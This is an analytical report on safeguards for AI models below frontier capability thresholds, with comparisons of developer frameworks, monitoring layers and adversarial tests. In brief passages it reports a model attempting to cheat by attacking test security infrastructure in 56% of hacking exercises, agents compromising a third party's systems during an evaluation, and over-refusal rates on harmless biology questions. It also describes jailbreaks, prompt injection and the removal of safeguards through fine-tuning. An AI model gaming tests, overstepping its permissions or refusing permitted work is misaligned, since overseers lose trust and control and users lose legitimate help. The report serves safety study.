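# Persistence of safety safeguards in AI models below frontier capability thresholds

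## Capability thresholds and the layers of protection around a model

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish safety frameworks that center on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set by a developer or a law, at which stronger safeguards are required. In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research nonprofit METR counted nine company policies with such thresholds, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

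A below-threshold model is one that its developer judges not to reach a particular capability threshold. Its protection comes from baseline safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, which the developer applies whether or not a model reaches a threshold. Threshold-triggered safeguards are the additional measures that a framework requires once a model reaches the threshold.

### Why safeguards follow capability

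If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, removing its safeguards does not change that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company had until then relied on its models' limitations, because in its evaluations even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses the same reasoning. It accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a serious attack.

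A below-threshold finding is a claim about what a model cannot do. It does not show whether the model's safeguards work, and a developer can make it about a model that has no safeguards.

A developer may also hesitate to run its heaviest protections around every model because they can disrupt legitimate work and use computing power. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring the company's own research runs at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. That figure is for internal training and evaluation, so it doesn't transfer directly to a public chatbot.

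The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm no longer applies to OpenAI's most capable models. In February 2026, the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and that September it placed Astra at Critical, the next level up. The argument still applies to less capable models.

### The main thresholds in plain words

Biology and chemistry allow the closest comparison between developers. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic also has two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes them as non-novel and novel weapons production, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them CB-1 and CB-2. Google has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels.

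| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level can do in biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention |
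| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them, with potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon |
| Google | Tracked Capability Level | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
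| Google | Critical Capability Level | Give the same actors enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI and Google use "critical" for different levels of capability. OpenAI's Critical is the higher of its two thresholds and concerns new weapons or full automation. Google's Critical Capability Level concerns help for actors of modest means, which looks closer to OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1. Anthropic's CB-2 is a much higher threshold. It involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

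All three developers define these levels by uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available tools, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 and Google with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these prevent a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Google does consider competitors' models later, when it decides how much risk remains after safeguards. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google counts its own release as adding less risk.

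Cybersecurity has separate thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Google also has a cyber threshold and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for the automation of AI research. A model can therefore be above one threshold and below another, so "below threshold" means little without a named threshold and domain.

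The requirements that follow from crossing a threshold also vary. At High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, along with tighter security. At Critical, it requires safeguards even during development. For CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters, access controls, bounties for people who find weaknesses, and security for the model itself. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Google prescribes a process of building safeguards, testing them, and having a governance body approve the remaining risk. A safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptable, must accompany the assessment only at the Critical levels.

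Developers revise their capability thresholds, so a model's status can change without any change to the model. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI announced in August that it would also change its framework.

### Five layers, and which of them a copy carries

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides its members' protections into model-level and system-level mitigations. Model-level mitigations are part of the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, while system-level mitigations run outside the model on the host's computers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model-level mitigations.

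**Training-data filtering** is the earliest layer of protection. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection is model-level, so every copy of the model has it. A prompt cannot draw out knowledge that the model lacks, but a user may be able to supply the missing material or add it through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data).

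Of the five layers, filtering is also the most likely to affect which side of a threshold a model falls on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model is relatively weak in offensive cybersecurity and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If a developer keeps a model below a threshold this way and someone else later trains the ability back in, the original classification no longer applies to the modified model.

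**Refusal training** comes next, in the later stages of a model's development. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and the resulting tendency, which can be stronger or weaker, is stored in the model's weights. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests (jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was meant to refuse), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rates Sol High for cybersecurity, which is below the Critical threshold. The comparison cannot separate the effect of threshold status from that of newer training methods, but it shows how much trained refusal can vary between consecutive models from one developer.

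A copy of a model keeps the refusals trained into it, but they are vulnerable to removal. Google warns that releasing a model's weights, or letting someone modify them without authorisation, may allow the removal of any safeguard trained into the model. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal representations in a way that weakens its safeguards, whether intentionally or accidentally.

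Some of what looks like refusal training in a hosted product comes from the host. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions that the site gives the model before each conversation improved its handling of harmful requests. The server supplies those instructions as text, so a downloaded copy of the model would start without them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more broadly when the company flags an account as higher risk, so that behaviour is in the weights but depends on a flag from outside the model.

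**Classifiers and monitors** are system-level protections. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scores text for signs of misuse. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with two sets of classifiers. In that plan, the first set reads the user's input and the model's output as it appears, updating its score with each new fragment of text so that it can interrupt an answer midway. The second, slower set reviews conversations afterwards, using a model that is inexpensive to run to scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. When a new jailbreak is found, staff retrain the classifiers against it.

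This last step matters for persistence because the host can repair a system-level safeguard after release without changing the model. OpenAI has also added classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as well as its words, but the host must run them separately, and they do not come with the weights. Someone who downloads a model could install their own filters, but a person planning to misuse it has no reason to.

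**Account enforcement** targets users rather than single requests. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Enforcement requires the provider to see the traffic and control the login. The provider can do neither when a downloaded model runs on a private computer, so this layer of protection is absent.

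**Vetted access** is the last layer, in which the provider checks who a customer is before loosening the other safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with additional blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives approved people and organisations direct access to Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. This difference shows that much of what protects a hosted model lies outside the model itself. OpenAI also restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users.

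### Three groups under one name

People use "below threshold" for models in three quite different positions.

The most familiar models below the thresholds are smaller or older hosted models, which users can reach only through the provider's servers. Every layer of protection is therefore available in principle, and the provider can add a classifier or withdraw the model at any time. But the provider may not spend the money, because the model has not crossed a threshold that would oblige it to. Google says that it does not reserve its mitigations for models that might pose severe risk and that it applies some of them before a model reaches any capability level, but it does not specify how much protection those models receive.

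Other models fall between two thresholds. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. GPT-5.6 Sol was between High and Critical in cybersecurity. Such models are below one threshold but already have the safeguards triggered by the threshold beneath it. We can therefore infer little from evidence that they resist attack about a small model that has never crossed a threshold.

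Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, are the hardest case. A developer may have carefully filtered the data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but whoever runs a copy decides whether to use any system-level safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges this difference in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, where its choice of mitigations depends on how it releases and distributes a model. Open-weight models do not always have low capability. Google's security rules allow the open release of a model that has reached one of its capability levels if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

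### What the thresholds leave out

The thresholds are based on the potential for catastrophe and are set high. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework for legal compliance includes a lower figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

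OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud, sexual abuse imagery and encouragement to self-harm mostly fail on severity or novelty, because they usually injure people one at a time and all existed before AI. A correct below-threshold rating therefore doesn't rule out these harms, since a model far too weak to advise a weapons-maker can still write a convincing fake letter from a bank.

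Developers handle these harms through baseline safeguards. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025) lists outside testing, usage policies, monitoring after release and techniques for tracing the origin of content among its measures for "non-frontier risks". Anthropic points to its Usage Policy, and its system card reports tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating in a separate chapter from its catastrophic-risk evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra likewise covers requests to commit fraud and protections for users under 18 separately from its finding on the Critical threshold.

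Even in a tracked domain, a model below the capability threshold can still give some help. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. According to OpenAI, a model in the lowest tier, which is below High, may provide material technical assistance to active cyber operations that use known methods. In biology and chemistry, it may offer minor uplift or lower barriers for experts.

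Measurements of whether a model has crossed a threshold are also uncertain. OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may reveal more later. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This caution helps with borderline models, but not with a model that tested well below the threshold and that someone later improved.

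### Present at release, and lasting afterwards

The question of whether safeguards persist below a threshold has two parts. The first is whether a given safeguard is present on the day of release, which is mostly up to the developer and can be partly checked in its own documents. The second is whether the safeguard still works after people have attacked it, after a customer has fine-tuned the model, or after the weights have spread. Someone has to test this by trying to break the safeguards, because it can't be determined from a developer's list of measures.

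A model can become more or less safe after launch. A hosted model might launch with weak refusals and become safer as its provider adds filters, or lose protection when the provider decides that the filters cost too much. An open-weight model might launch with excellent refusals, but its later safety depends on its tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard in the weights survives tampering. Its developer can publish a better version later, but cannot recall or repair the copies that people already have.

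## What developers apply to models below their thresholds

### What the frameworks require

For models below its High capability threshold, OpenAI's framework requires little more than a finding that they are below it. OpenAI runs automated capability tests on each model the framework covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI then protects the model under its ordinary policies.

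Some models may never reach that stage. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers an older model again if the company greatly changes how people can use it, such as by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. The framework's list of covered models includes distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly. According to a footnote, when OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already placed below High, the result will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

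This rule is sensible for capability, since a compressed copy is unlikely to be more capable than its parent model. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it any better at biology, and the footnote makes an exception only for a significant gain in capability, so weakened refusals alone would not qualify.

Outsiders also learn less about a model below High. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasoning behind its decision for major releases, but it promises to describe the safeguards only for models beyond a High threshold. It also mentions outside stress tests of safeguards "in particular" for those models.

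OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework dropped the levels below High, "low" and "medium", because they had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI's obligations are now much the same for a model that barely misses High as for one that misses it by a wide margin. The one exception is that OpenAI will start building safeguards when a model looks likely to reach High, without waiting for a formal finding. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, so only baseline safeguards now apply to political manipulation: usage policies, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and investigations of misuse.

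Google does not specify how much protection a model below its capability levels receives. Anthropic ties its automated biological filters to CB-1 and is similarly unspecific about models below that threshold.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, still appears to be the published text, but the company said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole thing, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, while a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's practice from training to deployment.

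OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical in September 2026, apparently before any update. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did delay Astra while it strengthened its protections. Still, the company was making its most important safeguard decisions before updating its written rules, and fewer of those rules apply to models below the thresholds.

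Much depends on who exercises the discretion. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How the small models crossed

In April 2025 OpenAI judged its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold, but still ran a monitor for biological risk on them. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer adding a specialised safeguard before a threshold required it. It also fits the rule about starting early on models that are approaching a threshold, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do for a model far below High.

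That year, Anthropic released the smaller models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, its baseline standard at the time. ASL-2 is one step below the ASL-3 protections that the company now attaches to CB-1.

The default then began to shift. In December 2025, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) still described safety measures for this fast model that were largely the same as those of GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, covers the first Instant model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

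OpenAI then began treating its whole range of models as High in both domains. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the designation to all three models released in July: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports that new versions of Sol and Luna, with the same designations, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The change included a new default model for free accounts, so free users now chat with a model above OpenAI's first threshold in both domains.

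Anthropic (2026) treats both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Haiku 5.5 is a small model meant for high-volume work such as summarising documents, but on four automated tests related to CB-1 it scored about the same as or higher than the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, and lower than Claude Opus 5.

| Release | Model | Developer's classification |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
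| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in the same two domains, below High in AI self-improvement |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1, below CB-2 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | CB-1, below CB-2 |

At these two companies, then, "small" has stopped meaning "below threshold", at least for new models in biology and chemistry. The models that have never crossed a first threshold are increasingly the older ones, along with models from developers further behind. (A caveat is that "treated as High" is a precautionary label. It commits the company to safeguards without proving that the model can do what the threshold describes.)

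The testing behind these labels is sometimes less extensive for smaller models. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its ability to help with known weapons, without the additional tests involving human experts and participants. Anthropic inferred that Haiku 5.5 falls below CB-2 because several more capable models do.

This inference is probably right, but it assumes that models rank in the same order on every skill, which isn't quite true. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic kept its conclusion because Haiku 5.5 had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences and struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

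### One monitor for three GPT-5.6 models

The three GPT-5.6 models share a developer, launch and official risk category but differ in capability and price, so comparing them can show which safeguards, if any, the cheaper models lose. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna as the company's lowest-cost option.

Models below their developers' thresholds don't seem to lose refusal training. OpenAI trained all three models to decline biological, chemical and cyber requests that break its policies, and their scores on severe biological requests are within a percentage point of each other. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

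All three models also run behind the same two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation's topic is biological, chemical or cyber. If it is, the text goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare a response with a list of threats and block it if the risk is high enough. Other conversations don't need to go to the reasoner, which should reduce the cost of running it.

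The monitor blocks more than the models themselves refuse. For example, it blocks large-scale automated searches for software flaws by users outside OpenAI's vetted programme, and help with some laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI can loosen some of these restrictions for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations, but it still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk help.

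For higher-risk cases, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers on Sol and Terra, but not on Luna. These look for patterns in the model's internal activity while it is composing an answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

Activation-based classifiers also help sort conversations by topic. For Sol and Terra, a conversation goes to the safety reasoner if either an activation-based classifier or an updated version of the older topic classifiers flags it. Luna has only the updated version of the older classifiers, so any dangerous conversation it misses never reaches the reasoner.

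It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI reports these figures for the whole system, not for each model, and Luna's may well be somewhat lower.

OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile, which is one likely reason it left Luna out. Another may be the engineering work that activation classifiers require. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a separate set of classifiers for each one, whereas it can reuse a monitor that reads text across models with less work.

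OpenAI supplements the monitor with account enforcement. It can put a suspicious account under closer monitoring or stricter blocking, cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or ban it. Enforcement relies on a pattern of behaviour over many conversations, so a person whom Luna's classifier misses once may still attract attention later. But the signals come from the same monitoring systems, so conversations that no classifier flags are unlikely to contribute much.

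OpenAI has also begun testing safeguards against Critical-level biological misuse, although none of these models has reached that threshold. It wrote four scenarios involving new kinds of threat, and outside experts helped turn them into six test tasks. When red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI calls this result early.

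### Narrower filters for Anthropic's smaller models

Anthropic varied the range of subjects its filters cover, whereas OpenAI varied the detection technology between Sol and Luna.

Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, including automated filters that look for attempts to get help with known weapons. Claude Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. All four models are at CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic added the extra protection to Opus 5.5, although the model had not reached the next threshold, because it judged the model much better than its sibling models at the kind of work that goes into new weapons.

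Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same (167.93 and 169.12) on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests into one score. But Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. If general capability had decided which filters to apply, the two models would likely have received the same ones.

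This seems a reasonable way to match protection to danger, provided the estimates are good. Its weakness is that when Opus 5.5 won't answer a biological question, the user can ask Sonnet 5.5, which is almost as capable in general and has narrower filters. If Anthropic is right about Sonnet 5.5's limits in biology, its answer will be less useful than one from Opus 5.5 would have been.

### Retrying a blocked prompt on a weaker model

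OpenAI built a version of that step into its products. It estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, so ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, let users easily retry a prompt on a lower-capability model.

The argument for this is a smaller version of the argument for thresholds. Honest users still get an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one, while dishonest users get only what a weaker model can provide. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats partly supports this argument. The company argues that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer than about a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task. Someone who retried at every step would in effect run the whole operation on the weaker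 model.

How safe this is depends on which weaker model answers. Terra and Luna use the same two-stage monitor, which may well block the prompt again. Models from before GPT-5.6 have older, more permissive safeguards, which are better for honest users but worse for security. The weaker model is also not necessarily below the threshold, since Luna is High in cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 Instant was too.

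The option to retry blocked prompts on a weaker model also makes that model's safeguards matter more. Many people whose prompts Sol blocked would otherwise have given up or rephrased. The retried prompts that OpenAI sends to the weaker model include a higher proportion of borderline cases than its usual traffic. To judge the policy, one would want to know what share of retried prompts the weaker model answers, and how many of those answers a stricter reviewer would have stopped.

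### Whether older models receive newer safeguards

A provider can strengthen a hosted model's baseline safeguards after release, even when no capability threshold requires it. Self-harm is outside the capability thresholds, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant improved on its test of difficult conversations about self-harm, responding acceptably 84.4% of the time at launch, 87.5% after an update in May and 93.7% after another in June.

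Replacing a model can undo such gains. In a separate test that simulated long conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of responses from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant stayed within policy, compared with 90.1% from the August version of Sol, which replaced it for paying users. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but saw no corresponding increase in bad answers in live trials. It said it would keep investigating the difference.

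The August Sol also did worse on disallowed sexual content, for which OpenAI applies an additional system-level safeguard to stop graphic material from reaching users.

The evidence on the specialised safeguards is less complete. The August versions of Sol and Luna came with the same protections as the July versions, which remain in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. There is little sign that OpenAI has upgraded the safeguards on models older than GPT-5.6. It introduced the activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, and because each model needs its own set, older models would not get them automatically. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards "with each successive launch" since February 2026, which suggests that improvements mostly arrive with new models.

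OpenAI followed the same pattern when it launched Astra. It added a monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions against the model's instructions or outside its permissions, to all of Astra's external work with tools. It did not extend this monitor to the GPT-5.6 models in either of its two launch announcements. Yet Sol, though less capable than Astra, seems to need the monitor more. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The tests were artificial and ran without the production safeguards, so the 56% figure does not describe ordinary use.

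For models "of Sol capability or higher", OpenAI now requires its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. This internal cutoff does not match any published threshold. Terra and Luna presumably fall below it, although they share Sol's High ratings.

### Why a company keeps safeguards, or thins them

If the frameworks require so little below a threshold, commercial considerations probably explain much of what companies do there.

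Reuse is perhaps the most important. OpenAI notes that many safeguards can serve several deployments, so that most launches may need few new ones. Once a company has paid for a text monitor to protect its flagship, putting the same monitor in front of a cheaper model costs comparatively little. This would account for much of the pattern in 2026. Sol, Terra and Luna share a monitor, and Anthropic used Opus 5's protections again for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The activation classifiers, which OpenAI has to build again for each model, are the part that Luna went without. (This is an inference from two companies' choices, and capability would explain some of the same facts.)

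Running costs, however, discourage developers from keeping safeguards, especially on cheap models. A monitor needs about as much computation to read a page of Luna's output as a page of Sol's, but OpenAI earns less from Luna's page. The company's estimate of roughly 20% overhead for internal monitoring comes from research runs on strong models. The percentage would be higher for a safeguard of similar absolute cost on a much cheaper model.

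Adding safeguards can also cause delays. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on protections. A company will accept such a delay for a flagship model at the Critical threshold, but it has much less reason to do so for a small model that needs no further protections under the company's own framework.

Needless refusals may be the strongest pressure on developers to loosen safeguards, because customers notice them every day. In OpenAI's tests of harmless questions about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and Sol about 1%. Across the same models, the share of safe responses to severe biological requests fell from 96.1% to 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI acknowledges a slight regression in safety between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The trade looks favourable, especially with a monitor as backup, but it slightly weakened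 the safeguard trained into the weights.

Better training can make a model both safer and more helpful. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful coding requests than Haiku 4.5 and also helped with more of the permitted security work (98.9% against 88.7%). When training improves both, a company has no commercial reason to hold back on safeguards.

A company can also offer vetted access, which lets security firms and biology laboratories apply for looser settings. It can then keep strict defaults for everyone else without losing its most demanding customers. Similarly, businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one abusive person without disrupting the whole application. Both arrangements make safeguards easier to keep, but only for hosted models.

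Concern for their reputation leads developers to add protections, mostly after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations compromised a third party's systems, which became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and widened its monitoring. Fear of lawsuits should have a similar effect, and it could also lead developers to protect models below their thresholds, since small models can be used for fraud too.

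Developers face less reputational pressure over below-threshold models because those models get less attention. The incident led OpenAI to spend heavily on models of Sol's capability and above. An old, cheap model attracts little press and earns little money, and its misuse tends to consist of small cases that nobody traces back to it.

### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower safeguards on models above a threshold. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in some domain and without comparable protections, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires in that domain. Such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, and strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model then achieve less.

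It allows the adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what has happened, judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does. If the rival has published the weights of a capable model, anyone running a copy can leave out the system-level safeguards, so a company could drop several layers of its own and still be more protective than the rival. The main constraint is the judgement that overall risk would not rise, which OpenAI makes itself.

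When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether any High model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework does not require a public announcement when the group does so.

OpenAI instead strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch in 2026. If it ever uses the clause, small models such as Luna would be likely candidates, because a rival's model without safeguards will match Luna's capabilities before it matches Astra's. Luna would still be officially classified as High, but its safeguards would be closer to those of a model below the threshold.

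## Adversarial tests of hosted models

OpenAI did not apply one of its detection systems to Luna, its cheapest model, and Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 narrower filters than Opus 5.5. How much this matters depends partly on how well the small models resist misuse on their own.

Small hosted models refuse harmful requests about as often as larger models of the same generation. They can be somewhat more vulnerable to hidden instructions, and models from a year earlier are much more vulnerable. Most of the recent models in these tests are above a first capability threshold, so the clearest below-threshold case is the older Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic found to be well short of the ASL-3 thresholds.

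### How the tests work

In the easiest test to run, the developer sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how often its replies break the rules. The scores are easy to compare between models, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI builds its sets around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. On the set for disallowed sexual content, about 5% of Sol's replies were unsafe, whereas OpenAI's simulation of normal ChatGPT traffic predicted about 0.07%.

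A fixed set of prompts can also make a model look safer than it is, because nobody is trying to get around the refusals. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every one. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time.

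In multi-turn tests, an adversary tries to get past the model's safeguards over the course of a conversation. Anthropic generates conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams, and checks whether the model starts to comply with harmful requests as the conversation develops. OpenAI tests its models against jailbreak strategies from its own red-teaming and reports their worst-case performance. It calls these results "directional rather than definitive", partly because the scores vary more as the attacker gets more attempts.

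In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for a user, who is usually the victim. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs recurring public competitions in which people look for such attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists the harms entrants try to cause, including leaking private data, destroying files and moving money.

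Prompt injection results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. An average can therefore hide a few scenarios in which a model is very weak.

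Expert red-teamers attack the whole product, including its classifiers. They generally look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. The usual measure is how long they take to find one.

OpenAI ran its disallowed-content, biology-refusal and jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, so those scores measure only the model-level safeguard. Anthropic also tests agents without its extra protections unless it notes otherwise.

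### Anthropic's models by size

Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, and 112 harmful tasks in which the model controlled a computer. It also ran a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
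| Injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than the much larger Opus 5.5 on both misuse tests. The gap in coding is about two requests out of 61, so it is safer to call them equal. Sonnet 5.5, in the middle of the range, refused 85.2% of the coding requests, and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. Without added instructions, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 99% of long conversations designed to draw out election abuses, the best result of any recent model Anthropic tested.

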